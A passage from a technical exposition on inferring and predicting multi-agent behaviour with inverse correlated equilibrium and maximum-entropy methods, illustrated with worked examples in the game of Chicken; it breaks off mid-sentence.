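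Repeating this for every deviation gives the inverse correlated equilibrium (ICE) polytope. A prediction σ̂ belongs to it if there are non-negative numbers η_f(g), summing to one for each f, such that

r_f(σ̂) = Σ η_f(g) r_g(σ) for every f in Φ,

where the sum runs over all g in Φ. These equations are linear in σ̂ and η together because σ is known. They number one for each combination of a deviation and a feature, and the multipliers add as many unknowns as there are pairs of deviations.

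The ICE polytope always contains the true behaviour, because each deviation can put all its weight on itself. The polytope is therefore never empty, and there is always at least one prediction. An observer who requires exact equilibrium, by contrast, may find that no sensible payoffs explain the record.

Geometrically, each deviation is a point whose coordinates are its regret features. The equations require every point of the prediction to lie in the convex hull of the true behaviour's points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The regret of a point in the hull under any w is then a weighted average of true regrets, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If a point of the prediction lies outside the hull, some direction w separates it from the hull, with the point further along w than every point in the hull. Under the payoffs given by that w, the prediction has more regret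 than the true behaviour.

The polytope contains predictions of behaviour, not estimates of the payoffs, though the multipliers used to choose a point from it can be read as payoff weights. Bestick and colleagues proposed a different method with the same name in 2013. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) describes that method as finding payoffs under which the recorded frequencies are approximately a correlated equilibrium, without modelling the equilibrium distribution itself. The paper compares it with a new maximum-likelihood method, which represents a correlated equilibrium of a two-by-two game as a mixture of the five corners of the game's correlated equilibrium polytope and fits the mixture and the payoffs together. On simulated games of Chicken, raising the number of observations from 500 to 2,000 reduced the average error in the weights from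 0.133 to 0.126 for Bestick's method and from 0.133 to 0.084 for the maximum-likelihood method. The results labelled "ICE" in that paper are for Bestick's method, so they are not evidence about the polytope described here.

### Chicken with one feature

If the observer of the 60/40 light uses the true payoff as the only feature, the only unknown is a single number that multiplies the whole payoff table. Waugh and colleagues used this set-up in their 2010 paper. The demonstrated regrets are those worked out earlier. For driver 1, they are −0.6 for stopping on green and −4 for going on red, and for driver 2 they are −0.4 and −6. Not deviating adds a regret of 0.

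With one feature, the points lie on a line, and their hull is the interval from −6 to 0. The four regrets of any prediction must fall in this interval. As before, GG, GS, SG and SS are the probabilities of the four outcomes, with driver 1's action first. Stopping on green has a regret of 10GG − GS for driver 1 and 10GG − SG for driver 2. Going on red has a regret of SS − 10SG for driver 1 and SS − 10GS for driver 2.

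The upper limit of 0 makes the prediction a correlated equilibrium of the true game. The lower limit of −6 arises because the unknown multiplier could be negative, in which case the drivers would enjoy crashing and dislike crossing alone. Under those payoffs, driver 2 would have gained 6 on average by going on red, and no driver may gain more than that by deviating from the prediction. GS and SG can therefore each be at most 0.6 + SS/10. This cuts off the two corners of the correlated equilibrium polytope at which the same driver always goes, and leaves the other three.

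The polytope still allows a wide range of behaviour. The drivers may crash in up to 1 in 21 meetings, or both stop in up to 10 in 12, even though neither outcome appears in the record. Driver 1 may cross alone in anywhere from about 3% to 63% of meetings.

The hull depends on the record. If the drivers had played the mixed Nash equilibrium, they would have been indifferent between their actions, all five regrets would be zero, and the polytope would contain only that equilibrium. If they had chosen independently at rates of 60% and 40%, they would have crashed in 24% of meetings, and the hull would run from −3.36 to 2.24. A prediction could then let a driver gain up to 2.24 on average by stopping on green, and could include crashes in up to 25.8% of meetings. The method only requires the prediction to do no worse than the record, even when the recorded coordination is poor.

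### Chicken with two features

Now suppose the observer knows that the drivers care about crashing and about crossing alone, but not how much or in which direction. Each deviation's regret features are again its effects on the frequency of crashes and the frequency of crossing alone, in that order. Both drivers share the same unknown weights.

| Deviation | Under the 60/40 light | Under a prediction |
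|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 stops on green | (0, −0.6) | (−GG, −GS) |
| Driver 1 goes on red | (0.4, 0) | (SG, SS) |
| Driver 2 stops on green | (0, −0.4) | (−GG, −SG) |
| Driver 2 goes on red | (0.6, 0) | (GS, SS) |
| Do nothing | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The convex hull of the demonstrated points is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0.6, 0) and (0, −0.6). The first coordinate is never negative in this triangle, so GG must be zero, and the second is never positive, so SS must be zero. No point in the triangle is further than 0.6 from the origin, so neither driver can cross alone in more than 60% of meetings. Since exactly one driver crosses in every meeting, each must cross in 40% to 60% of them.

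Each limit comes from drivers with particular payoffs. Drivers who care only about avoiding crashes cannot gain by deviating from the 60/40 light, but they could gain by stopping on green if the prediction included any crashes. Drivers who care only about getting across also cannot gain by deviating, but they could if both cars sometimes stopped, by going on red. The 60% limit comes from drivers who enjoy crashing, since running red lights gets them more crashes when the other driver has more greens.

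An even light is among the predictions that remain. Under this light, Driver 1's deviation "go on red" has regret features (0.5, 0), halfway between the demonstrated points (0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0). "Stop on green" gives (0, −0.5), halfway between (0, −0.4) and (0, −0.6). Driver 2's points are the same.

An observer using one feature could predict crashes in almost 5% of meetings, but an observer using two cannot predict any. The second observer knows less about the drivers but has to stay closer to their recorded behaviour, because under strong rationality a prediction must pass for every set of payoffs that the observer has not ruled out. A crash that would be acceptable if its harm were known is unacceptable when that harm could be arbitrarily large.

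If each driver has their own weights for crashing and crossing, there are four features, and each driver's points are zero in the other driver's two coordinates. Driver 1's "stop on green" then limits GS to at most 0.6 and "go on red" limits SG to at most 0.4, so the only remaining prediction is the 60/40 light itself.

In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) prove that if every reward function and every deviation is allowed, a prediction with no more regret than the true behaviour must be identical to it. They prove this for games played over several steps, of which a one-shot game is the simplest case. Take a reward that is −1 to everyone at one particular outcome and 0 elsewhere. Any player can avoid that outcome by switching from their action in it to another, so the regret equals the outcome's probability. A prediction with no more regret than the true behaviour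 therefore cannot give that outcome a higher probability than the true behaviour does. The same holds for every outcome, and since both distributions sum to one, they must be identical.

Using a long list of features with unrestricted weights is therefore cautious, but it can make the method pointless, because a table of recorded frequencies would do just as well. It also makes sampling error harder to remove. If a traffic light set to split green lights 60/40 between two drivers gives them 57 and 43 in 100 meetings, an observer who allows each driver separate weights has to predict 57% and 43%.

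### Restricting the weights

Observers usually know something about payoffs, such as that drivers dislike crashing. Waugh and colleagues allow for this by requiring strong rationality only for weights in a known convex set K that contains zero. The difference between r_f(σ̂) and the average Σ η_f(g) r_g(σ) then only needs to have a zero or negative inner product with every w in K, rather than be zero itself. If K contains all vectors with no negative entries, each regret feature of the prediction must be at most the corresponding average.

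In Chicken, suppose the observer knows that the weight on crashing is zero or negative and the weight on crossing is zero or positive. No demonstrated deviation is profitable under any such weights, so the largest true regret is always zero, the regret from not deviating. The prediction must then be a correlated equilibrium for all these weights at once. This still rules out crashes and joint stops, because the drivers might care about only one of the two features. But the 60% limit no longer applies, since it depended on drivers who enjoy crashing, and the light may now favour either driver in any proportion.

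If the observer also knows that a crash is between 5 and 20 times as bad as a crossing is good, checking the two extremes is enough. GS and SG must each be at least 20 times GG, and SS can be at most five times GS and at most five times SG. The table shows how the limits tighten as the set of possible weights grows. Each row allows all the payoffs in the row above and more.

| What the observer knows about the payoffs | Crashes | Both stop | Driver 1 crosses alone |
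|---|---|---|---|
| A crash is exactly 10 times as bad as a crossing is good | 0–4.8% | 0–83.3% | 0–100% |
| A crash is 5 to 20 times as bad | 0–2.4% | 0–71.4% | 0–100% |
| Drivers do not like crashing or dislike crossing | 0 | 0 | 0–100% |
| Only that the drivers share the same weights | 0 | 0 | 40–60% |
| Nothing, and the drivers' weights may differ | 0 | 0 | 60% |

In the first three rows, the only fact about the record that affects the predictions is that it is an equilibrium, so any other equilibrium for the same weights would permit the same predictions. The share of meetings in which each driver crosses matters only if the observer allows for drivers with perverse tastes, which is an unsatisfying reason for a prediction to be accurate. An observer who cares about that share would do better to impose it directly.

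### Which deviations to compare

So far, the observer has compared each deviation under the prediction with every deviation under the true behaviour. Waugh and colleagues let the observer choose a smaller comparison set, Φ_f, for each deviation f. The weights η_f can then be positive only for deviations in Φ_f, which makes the constraints stricter.

One option is to compare each player's deviations only with that player's own deviations. The full comparison, across all players, allows one player's regret to rise as long as it does not exceed the highest regret in the group, so a prediction can shift regret from one player to another. Under the narrower comparison, no player's regret can rise, so their total regret cannot rise either. In the two-feature version of Chicken, this has the same effect as giving the drivers separate weights and leaves only the 60/40 light.

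The polytope also depends on whether the observer counts doing nothing as a deviation. With the true payoff as the only feature, every other deviation from the 60/40 light lowers a driver's expected payoff by at least 0.4. Including the do-nothing deviation raises the upper end of the hull to zero, so the polytope still contains the mixed Nash equilibrium, where deviating leaves a driver's expected payoff unchanged. If the observer leaves it out, the hull ends at −0.4, and every deviation from the prediction must also lower the expected payoff by at least 0.4. The drivers can then crash in at most 1 meeting in 105 and both stop in at most 20%. An observer who has reason to think that the players strictly prefer to comply can therefore rule out many fragile equilibria by excluding the do-nothing deviation.

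### Regret matching

The strictest option is to compare each deviation only with itself. The prediction must then have the same regret features as the true behaviour for every deviation, a condition Waugh and colleagues call regret matching. The regret under every w is therefore the same as under the true behaviour. Regret matching also removes the choice of η, which makes the optimisation problem smoother.

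In small games, regret matching often just reproduces the data. With the true payoff as the only feature in Chicken, matching the four regrets gives GS = 0.6 + 10GG, SG = 0.4 + 10GG and SS = 100GG. The four probabilities then sum to 1 + 121GG, so GG must be zero and the prediction is the 60/40 light. A game with N players, A actions each and K features has NA(A − 1)K equations and A^N − 1 free probabilities. With two players there are always more equations than free probabilities, though some equations may be redundant. With seven players, four actions and four features, there are 336 equations and 16,383 free probabilities, so the prediction has much more freedom to differ from the data.

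Regret matching is stricter than necessary, even for an observer who wants the regret to stay exactly the same under every w. Waugh and colleagues show this with a single player who has three actions, x, y and y′. Action x has utility 0, and y and y′ each have utility 1. If the player always chooses y, matching the regret features forces the observer to predict y. Predicting y′ would give the same regret under every w, but regret matching rules it out because it treats replacing y′ with x and replacing y with x as different deviations.

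Waugh and colleagues proposed regret matching in their 2010 paper, where they called it feature regret matching and noted that it tends to copy the data when there are few players. They also offered a looser formulation, internal regret matching, in which a player's regret after each recommended action must not rise. This is still stricter than the later polytope, which limits only the highest regret in the group.

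The 2010 paper divided the possible weights into regions and did not yet use duality to remove them. For each player and each recommended action x, a region contains the weights w for which a particular replacement y′ would have been the best one in the record. Within a region, the demonstrated regret is linear in w. The predicted regret is the largest of several linear functions, so it is convex, and it remains convex after subtracting the demonstrated regret. A convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so if the predicted regret is no greater than the demonstrated regret at every corner of a region, the same is true throughout the region.

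This gives a finite list of linear constraints, but it can be exponentially long in the number of features. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and a single region covers them all, that region has more than a million corners with 20 features. The authors suggested adding constraints only as needed, and also gave an approximate algorithm that repeatedly looks for the weights under which the prediction does worst. For Chicken, they reported a prediction with crashes in 3.7% of meetings and each driver crossing alone in 33.3%, and described it as a correlated equilibrium. By these figures, a driver would gain 0.37 − 0.333 = 0.037 by stopping on green, so the prediction is only approximately a correlated equilibrium.

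The 2011 duality argument removed the need for the polytope's corners. The number of equations grows linearly with the number of features, which does not affect the number of multipliers.

### Preserving welfare

Strong rationality limits what players could gain by deviating but does not guarantee them a minimum payoff. In Chicken with one feature, the 60/40 light gives the two drivers a total of 1 per meeting, but the polytope also contains equilibria in which they earn nothing. Tang and colleagues make the same point with a game that has two correlated equilibria with different payoffs. A learner who picks the wrong one matches the experts' regret exactly but gives the players different payoffs than the experts received.

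The remedy that Waugh and colleagues propose is to add utility matching, which requires each player's average features to be the same under the prediction as under the true behaviour:

uᵢ(σ̂) = uᵢ(σ) for every player i.

This is equivalent to preserving every player's average payoff under all possible weights, by a result Abbeel and Ng proved for single agents. The constraints are linear and there are only N × K of them, so they add little computation. Methods for inferring a single agent's payoffs often use this constraint alone. With several agents it does not replace the regret constraints, because it does not account for what would happen if a player deviated.

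Chicken is again small enough for utility matching to determine the whole prediction. The drivers can earn a total of 1 only if exactly one of them crosses at every meeting, and their individual payoffs of 0.6 and 0.4 then determine the share of meetings at which each crosses. In larger games, many distributions give the same average payoffs, so utility matching preserves welfare without fully determining the rest of the prediction. It is most useful when the players have found an unusually good equilibrium, since low regret alone gives an observer no reason to expect one.

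### What the prediction inherits

A strongly rational prediction has no more regret than the true behaviour under all weights, including the true ones. So if the true behaviour is an ε-equilibrium for a set of deviations, the prediction is too, and the observer can be sure of this without knowing the payoffs or ε.

For correlated equilibrium, the exact guarantee requires Φ to contain every complete replacement rule, and there are usually far too many to include. If Φ contains only single replacements, the prediction's internal regret is at most ε, but its swap regret can be as high as Aε, where A is the largest number of actions that any player has. So if the true behaviour is an ε-correlated equilibrium, the prediction is guaranteed only to be an Aε-correlated equilibrium. For example, if drivers with four routes could save at most one minute by deviating from their true behaviour, they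 could save at most four by deviating from the prediction. If the true behaviour is an exact correlated equilibrium, the prediction is too.

The guarantee also weakens gradually as the prediction falls short of strong rationality. Tang and colleagues define the regret gap as the difference between the learner's regret and the expert's, and credit the idea to Waugh and colleagues. If the expert's behaviour is a δ₁-correlated equilibrium and the regret gap is at most δ₂, the learner's behaviour is a (δ₁ + δ₂)-correlated equilibrium.

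Approximate Nash equilibrium also carries over to the prediction, but only in two-player constant-sum games, where the two payoffs always sum to a constant C. In these games, the observer can let Φ contain only the fixed deviations, which commit a player to one action. Waugh and colleagues show that if the true behaviour is an ε-Nash equilibrium, the players' individual action frequencies under the prediction form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium.

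The proof extends the zero-sum argument of the previous section to approximate equilibria. Suppose the players average v₁ and v₂ under the prediction, so that v₁ + v₂ = C. If player 1 switches to any strategy of their own while player 2 follows the prediction, player 1 faces player 2's overall frequencies and earns at most v₁ + ε. Likewise, if player 2 ignores the recommendations and randomises independently at their own overall frequencies, player 2 earns at most v₂ + ε against player 1's frequencies. When both randomise independently, player 1 therefore earns at least C − v₂ − ε = v₁ − ε. Since no strategy earns player 1 more than v₁ + ε against player 2's frequencies, player 1 can gain at most 2ε by deviating. The same argument applies to player 2.

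The guarantee covers each player's action frequencies but not the joint prediction. For example, if both players in rock-paper-scissors choose independently and uniformly, which is the Nash equilibrium, all the fixed deviations have zero regret. A prediction that spreads its probability evenly over the six outcomes that are not ties has the same regrets, so it belongs to the polytope. Each player still uses each action a third of the time, as in the Nash equilibrium. But a player who hears "rock" can infer that the other will play paper or scissors, and would gain an average of 0.5 by switching to scissors. An observer who wants to predict the joint outcomes has to multiply the two players' frequencies.

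## What maximum entropy adds when payoffs are known

An observer who knows every payoff still has to choose among a game's many correlated equilibria. Ortiz and colleagues propose choosing the one with the highest Shannon entropy, which they call the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium. Every game has exactly one, since averaging two equilibria tied for the highest entropy would give another correlated equilibrium with higher entropy.

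### The form of the solution

Write gᵢ(y, a) for what player i would gain at outcome a by playing y instead of their action aᵢ. The maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium then has the form

σ(a) = (1/Z) · exp(−Σ λᵢ(aᵢ, y) · gᵢ(y, a)),

where the sum runs over all players i and all alternative actions y, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. There is one multiplier λ for each player and each ordered pair of actions, and none of them is negative. If all the multipliers are zero, every outcome is equally likely. A positive multiplier makes an outcome less likely if the player would gain there by deviating, and more likely if the player would lose.

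A multiplier λ can be positive only if its equilibrium condition is binding, meaning that the player would neither gain nor lose on average from that deviation. If the observer allowed the player to gain a small amount ε from the deviation, the highest possible entropy would rise by about λε.

With n players and at most m actions each, there are at most nm(m − 1) multipliers, which Ortiz and colleagues write as O(nm²). Ten players with four actions each need 120 multipliers, while a full list of joint-action probabilities would have more than a million entries. But the formula also needs the payoffs, and calculating Z directly means adding more than a million terms.

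The formula cannot describe an equilibrium in which some outcomes never happen, because an exponential is never zero. In the Moulin and Vial game, for instance, Top–Left is the only correlated equilibrium, so the other eight outcomes have probability zero. Ortiz and colleagues note that the problem disappears if players may gain up to some small ε by deviating. Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, suggest first repeatedly removing any action that is always worse than another, until no such action remains. In the Moulin and Vial game, this leaves only Top–Left.

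### Two games of Chicken

To solve the running example, we start with all four outcomes equally likely. The red-light conditions hold easily, but the green-light conditions fail, because a driver who goes is as likely to crash as to get across. Only the two green-light multipliers need to be positive, and by symmetry they have the same value, λ.

In a crash, each driver would have gained 10 by stopping, so the crash has weight e^(−20λ). When one driver crosses alone, they would have lost 1 by stopping, so that outcome has weight e^λ. When both stop, the weight is 1. The green-light conditions bind when each driver crosses alone ten times as often as the two crash. This requires e^λ = 10e^(−20λ), so λ = (ln 10)/21 ≈ 0.110. Dividing the weights by their sum, 3.343, gives the predicted probabilities.

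| | Driver 2 goes | Driver 2 stops |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 goes | 3.3% | 33.4% |
| Driver 1 stops | 33.4% | 29.9% |

The drivers do not act independently. Driver 1 goes in 1 out of every 11 meetings in which driver 2 goes, but in more than half of those in which driver 2 stops. The entropy of their joint behaviour is 1.74 bits, compared with 0.97 for the 60/40 traffic light and 0.88 for the mixed Nash equilibrium.

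Each driver averages zero in this equilibrium, because each crosses alone exactly ten times as often as the two crash, so gains and losses cancel. No correlated equilibrium can be worse for a driver, since a driver can always get zero by stopping every time. Ortiz and colleagues expect that games will generally have equilibria both better and worse for the players than the one with the highest entropy, but this game has none that is worse.

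*Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2011) is mainly about games played over many steps. It uses a milder version of Chicken in which each driver either stays on course or swerves.

| | Driver 2 stays | Driver 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 stays | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Driver 1 swerves | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

In this game, the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium makes all four outcomes equally likely. A driver told to stay would gain 1 by swerving if the other stays and lose 1 if the other swerves, so the average gain is zero. A driver told to swerve would also gain nothing on average by staying. An observer who knew only that there are four possible outcomes would make the same prediction, so knowing the payoffs adds nothing to it.

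In the milder game, both drivers are always indifferent between their two actions, yet every multiplier is zero because the distribution with the highest entropy already satisfies the conditions. A positive multiplier does imply indifference, but Ortiz and colleagues overstate the connection when they write that a multiplier is positive if and only if the player is indifferent.

### A guarantee on log-loss

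The usual justification for maximum entropy is that one should not assume more than one knows. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give a more precise one, which they trace to Topsøe's 1979 work. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the true distribution belongs to some closed, convex set, and wants to minimise the worst-case expected log-loss over that set. Under very general conditions, the best forecast is the member of the set with the highest entropy.

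The correlated equilibria of a game form such a set, and the formula above makes the proof short. Taking logarithms and averaging over the players' actual behaviour gives

log-loss = log Z + Σ λ · (regret of the deviation under actual play),

where the sum runs over all single replacements. In a correlated equilibrium no regret is positive. Since no multiplier is negative, the log-loss is at most log Z. No other forecast can guarantee as little, because the players might be in the maximum-entropy equilibrium itself. Its entropy is log Z, and any forecast that differs from it would then have a higher expected log-loss.

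In the original Chicken, log Z is 1.74 bits. The maximum-entropy forecast has a log-loss of 1.58 bits if the drivers follow the 60/40 light and 1.74 bits if they play the mixed Nash equilibrium. A forecast that treats all four outcomes as equally likely always has a log-loss of 2 bits, so knowing the payoffs lowers the log-loss by at least 0.26 bits per meeting. Ziebart and colleagues point out that this also guarantees a growth rate for gamblers. If a gambler splits their money according to the forecast, and bets on the outcome that occurs pay four times the stake, their wealth grows at a long-run rate of at least 20% per meeting. In the milder game, the guaranteed growth is zero.

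The guarantee depends on the players being in a correlated equilibrium. Suppose the drivers choose independently, one going straight 60% of the time and the other 40%. Both could gain by stopping on green. The log-loss rises to 2.42 bits, which is worse than treating all outcomes as equally likely, and the gambler would lose about a quarter of their wealth per meeting. Small departures from equilibrium do less harm because each unit of regret from stopping on green adds only 0.16 bits.

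Even when the condition holds, preparing for the worst case may not be sensible. An observer who sees a traffic light at the crossing has good reason to expect the drivers to follow it, but this expectation doesn't affect the maximum-entropy forecast. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether people should use maximum entropy, but they warn that all worst-case methods have problems and that maximum entropy can conflict with the Bayesian rule for updating beliefs.

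### Unpredictable players and local structure

Ortiz and colleagues also justify their choice from the players' point of view. They imagine players negotiating a joint strategy, each wanting their own behaviour to be hard to predict from what the others do. They measure this by conditional entropy, the uncertainty about one player's action that remains once the others' actions are known. In the maximum-entropy equilibrium, no player can raise their own conditional entropy by moving to another correlated equilibrium that leaves the others' joint behaviour unchanged. The entropy of the whole distribution equals the entropy of the others' behaviour plus the player's conditional entropy, so such a move would raise the total, which is already as high as possible.

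In the maximum-entropy equilibrium of the original Chicken game, about 0.79 bits of uncertainty remain about driver 1's action once driver 2's is known, whereas none remains under a traffic light. This unpredictability suits players with something to hide, such as poker players or military patrols. Drivers at a crossing would rather be predictable, so unpredictability gives an observer little reason to expect them to play this equilibrium.

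The formula also has a useful property in large games where each player's payoff depends on only a few others. Suppose five shops stand in a row, and each shop's profit depends only on its own price and those of the shops next door. The formula then has one factor for each shop, involving only that shop and its immediate neighbours. Statisticians call such a distribution a Markov random field, and its structure shows which players' actions become independent once others are known. Once an observer knows the prices at shops 2 and 3, shop 1's price gives no further information about the prices at shops 4 and 5. The observer needs both prices because shop 2's profit depends on shops 1 and 3 together, so the prices at those two shops can still be correlated when only shop 2's price is known.

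These independence relations depend only on the network, not the payoffs. When the network is close to a tree, they also make it possible to calculate probabilities without listing every outcome. For other networks, Ortiz and colleagues suggest Gibbs sampling, which approximates the distribution by repeatedly redrawing one player's action given the others'.

### Finding the multipliers

The best multipliers are those that minimise log Z, which is a convex function of them. Ortiz and colleagues do this with two algorithms that adjust each multiplier according to the regret of its deviation under the current prediction. Both split the regret into R⁺, the average gain from outcomes where deviating helps, and R⁻, the average loss from outcomes where it hurts. If R⁺ is larger, the deviation is still profitable and the multiplier goes up. Otherwise it goes down, but never below zero. At each step,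 the two algorithms add the following amounts:

- logarithmic gradient: (1/2c) · ln(R⁺/R⁻)
- gradient ascent with a changing step size: (1/c) · (R⁺/(R⁺ + R⁻) − 1/2)

The constant c keeps the steps from being too large. It must be at least as large as the sum of the absolute gains and losses from deviating at any one outcome. In the original Chicken game, this sum is largest in a crash, where each of the two drivers would gain 10 by stopping, so c is 20.

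If all multipliers start at zero, the first logarithmic step raises the green-light multipliers to 0.058, and the predicted crash rate falls from 25% to 9.2%. The next two steps bring it to 5.4% and 4.2%, and each further step closes just over half of the remaining gap to the correct multiplier. The other algorithm's first step lowers the crash rate only to 17.9%. Ortiz and colleagues prove that both algorithms converge but do not say how fast.

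The players could run these algorithms themselves while negotiating. Each player proposes a joint distribution based on their own payoffs, an arbiter multiplies the proposals together and rescales the result, and each player then adjusts their proposal to reduce their own regret. No player has to reveal their payoffs. Ortiz and colleagues hoped that maximum entropy might also describe the outcome of more ordinary learning. But in their preliminary experiments, players who learned from past regret did not seem to settle on any particular correlated equilibrium, including the maximum-entropy one.

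*A Coupled Optimization Framework for Correlated Equilibria in Normal-Form Games* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also multiplies proposals together. It adds an entropy term to each player's objective and derives a closed-form solution, which avoids a long search. The solution is only an approximate correlated equilibrium, and how close it comes depends on the strength of the entropy term.

### Duplicated actions

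Maximum entropy starts from equal probabilities for all outcomes, so its predictions can depend on how the observer divides them up. Suppose that in the milder game of Chicken the observer records driver 1's swerves as two actions, "swerve left" and "swerve right", with identical payoffs. No one's incentives have changed, but the game now has six outcomes instead of four.

If all six outcomes are equally likely, driver 1 swerves two-thirds of the time, and a driver 2 told to swerve would do better to stay. The condition that driver 2 obeys when told to swerve now needs a positive multiplier μ. The two outcomes in which both drivers swerve, one for each direction driver 1 can take, each have a weight of e^(−μ). The outcome in which driver 1 stays and driver 2 swerves has a weight of e^μ, and the other three outcomes each have a weight of 1. The condition binds when 2e^(−μ) = e^μ, so e^μ =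 √2, and the weights sum to 3 + 2√2. Combining driver 1's two swerve directions gives the following predictions.

| | One "swerve" action | "Left" and "right" listed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay and crash | 25% | 17.2% |
| Only driver 1 stays | 25% | 24.3% |
| Only driver 2 stays | 25% | 34.3% |
| Both swerve | 25% | 24.3% |

The predicted crash rate falls from 25% to 3 − 2√2, or about 17%. With k identical ways to swerve, the rate would be 1/(1 + √k)², which is 6.25% when k = 9. As k grows, the prediction approaches the equilibrium in which driver 1 always swerves and driver 2 always stays.

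Philosophers and computer scientists call this representation dependence. Halpern and Koller show in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* that it is hard to avoid altogether. A method whose conclusions never depend on how the problem is described cannot draw many of the standard default conclusions, which go beyond what the evidence strictly implies. They therefore look for weaker kinds of invariance.

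This result partly defends maximum entropy, since any rule that chooses one prediction from many has to go beyond the evidence. The log-loss argument is a stronger defence because it determines which list of outcomes to use. An observer who will be scored on whether each driver stays or swerves should list those four outcomes, and the forecast with the best worst-case score is then 25% for each. Listing left and right separately is correct only if the score also depends on predicting the direction. Using the wrong list makes little difference here by this standard, since it raises the highest possible log-loss on the four outcomes from 2 bits to 2.04. However, it noticeably changes the prediction of how often drivers crash.

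The observer can also correct for duplicates directly by starting from a distribution with unequal probabilities. If that distribution gives "swerve left" and "swerve right" half the usual probability each, the equilibrium closest to it again has a crash rate of 25%.

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, automate this correction with a measure they call affinity entropy. They first calculate how similar a player's actions are by comparing their payoffs across everything the other players might do. In the simplest case, where B and C are exact copies of each other and A is completely different, affinity entropy is

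1 − x_A² − (x_B + x_C)²,

where each x is the probability of an action. It is highest when A has probability 1/2 and the two copies share the other half. Liu and colleagues use this as the starting point and choose the coarse correlated equilibrium closest to it.

Liu and colleagues tested the method by ranking 17 language models in a game where one player chooses a prompt and two others choose models to answer it. They then added up to 500 redundant prompts chosen to make one top-ranked model look bad. That model fell under Elo ratings, which reflect average performance, but stayed first under affinity entropy. Rankings based on Shannon entropy also changed, so the problem occurs outside toy examples too. The guarantee covers only exact copies, although Liu and colleagues report that the rankings changed gradually when the added prompts were merely similar. The observer must also decide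 how similar two actions must be to count as nearly the same.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by not choosing an equilibrium. It uses a series of linear programmes to make the largest gain from deviating as low as possible, then the next largest, and so on. The resulting gains are unique and do not change when someone duplicates an action. They are enough to rank actions, but many distributions can produce the same gains, so they do not always provide a prediction of behaviour.

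### Other ways to choose an equilibrium

Many selection rules assume something about what the players want as a group. Ziebart and colleagues list rules that maximise the players' total payoff, or the payoff of the best-off player, the worst-off player, or one chosen player. In the original Chicken, every traffic light maximises the total, whichever driver it favours, but the even traffic light is the only equilibrium that maximises the worst-off driver's payoff.

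Such rules also require the observer to compare payoffs between players. Measuring one player's payoffs in cents instead of dollars can change which equilibrium has the highest total payoff, but the set of correlated equilibria stays the same, and so does the one with the highest entropy.

Marris and colleagues (2021) propose a rule that is close to maximum entropy but easier to compute. It maximises the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ σ(a)², which, like entropy, is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The solution comes from a quadratic programme, which standard solvers handle efficiently, and outcomes of probability zero cause no difficulty. Grünwald and Dawid's argument extends to other measures of loss, and the Gini impurity corresponds to the Brier score, which is based on squared errors. Choosing between the two rules therefore partly means choosing how to score forecasts.

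An observer with relevant experience can instead choose the correlated equilibrium with the lowest relative entropy, Σ σ(a) log(σ(a)/t(a)), to some prior distribution t. Maximum entropy is the special case where t gives every outcome the same probability. Suppose drivers at similar crossings crash in 10% of meetings, each driver crosses alone in 40%, and both stop in 10%. This prior is not a correlated equilibrium under the assumed payoffs, because the drivers crash too often. The table compares the equilibrium closest to it with the other rules' predictions.

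| Rule | Crash | Each driver crosses alone | Both stop | Log-loss if drivers follow the 60/40 light | Highest log-loss in any correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy | 3.3% | 33.4% | 29.9% | 1.58 bits | 1.74 bits |
| Highest Gini impurity | 3.3% | 32.7% | 31.3% | 1.61 bits | 1.77 bits |
| Best for the worst-off driver | 0% | 50% | 0% | 1.00 bits | Infinite |
| Closest to the prior | 4.3% | 42.7% | 10.2% | 1.23 bits | 2.96 bits |

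The entropy and Gini rules almost agree. The larger differences come from what the observer assumes beyond the payoffs. Maximum entropy predicts that both drivers will stop in about 30% of meetings, while the prior reduces this to 10% with the same payoffs. A rule based on a guess about the players does better if the guess is right, but can do far worse if it is wrong.

Maximum entropy and the Gini rule also share a weakness that comes from the geometry of the equilibrium polytope. Nau and colleagues proved in 2004 that, except in trivial games, Nash equilibria lie on the polytope's boundary, which implies that the maximum-entropy equilibrium lies there too. If it were in the interior, no equilibrium condition would limit its entropy, so all outcomes would be equally likely. The players would then be acting independently, so this would be a Nash equilibrium in the interior, which the proof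 rules out.

On the boundary, at least one deviation leaves a player's average payoff unchanged, so a small error in the assumed payoffs can make it profitable. To avoid this, the observer can require every deviation to reduce the player's average payoff by at least a certain amount. In the original Chicken, a minimum reduction of 0.1 lowers the crash rate in the maximum-entropy prediction from 3.3% to 2.4%. The largest minimum that any distribution can satisfy is 0.5, and only the even traffic light does so.

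## Maximum entropy with unknown payoffs: the algorithm and its tests

The maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium requires known payoffs, while the ICE polytope does not but contains many possible predictions. MaxEnt ICE combines the two by predicting the joint distribution with the highest entropy among those that have no more regret than the recorded play, whatever the payoffs are. Waugh and colleagues published the method in 2011, with an algorithm and tests on a simulated road network. The guarantee on worst-case log-loss from the known-payoff case still holds if the players' true behaviour lies in the polytope, though sampling error can put it slightly outside.

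### The programme and its dual

The method solves the following problem:

maximise H(σ̂), subject to r_f(σ̂) = Σ η_f(g) r_g(σ̃) for every f in Φ.

As before, the multipliers η_f(g) are non-negative and sum to one for each deviation f. Both σ̂ and η are unknown. The constraints are linear and entropy is concave, so the problem is convex, and exactly one prediction solves it.

The number of unknowns can still be large. Waugh and colleagues tested the method on a game in which seven drivers each choose one of four routes home, so there are 4⁷ = 16,384 outcomes and as many probabilities to find. Each driver has 12 single replacements, which makes 84 deviations and 84² = 7,056 multipliers. The dual problem is much smaller. It has one vector of weights, λ_f, for each deviation, and with four features per outcome that comes to 336 numbers. The dual minimises

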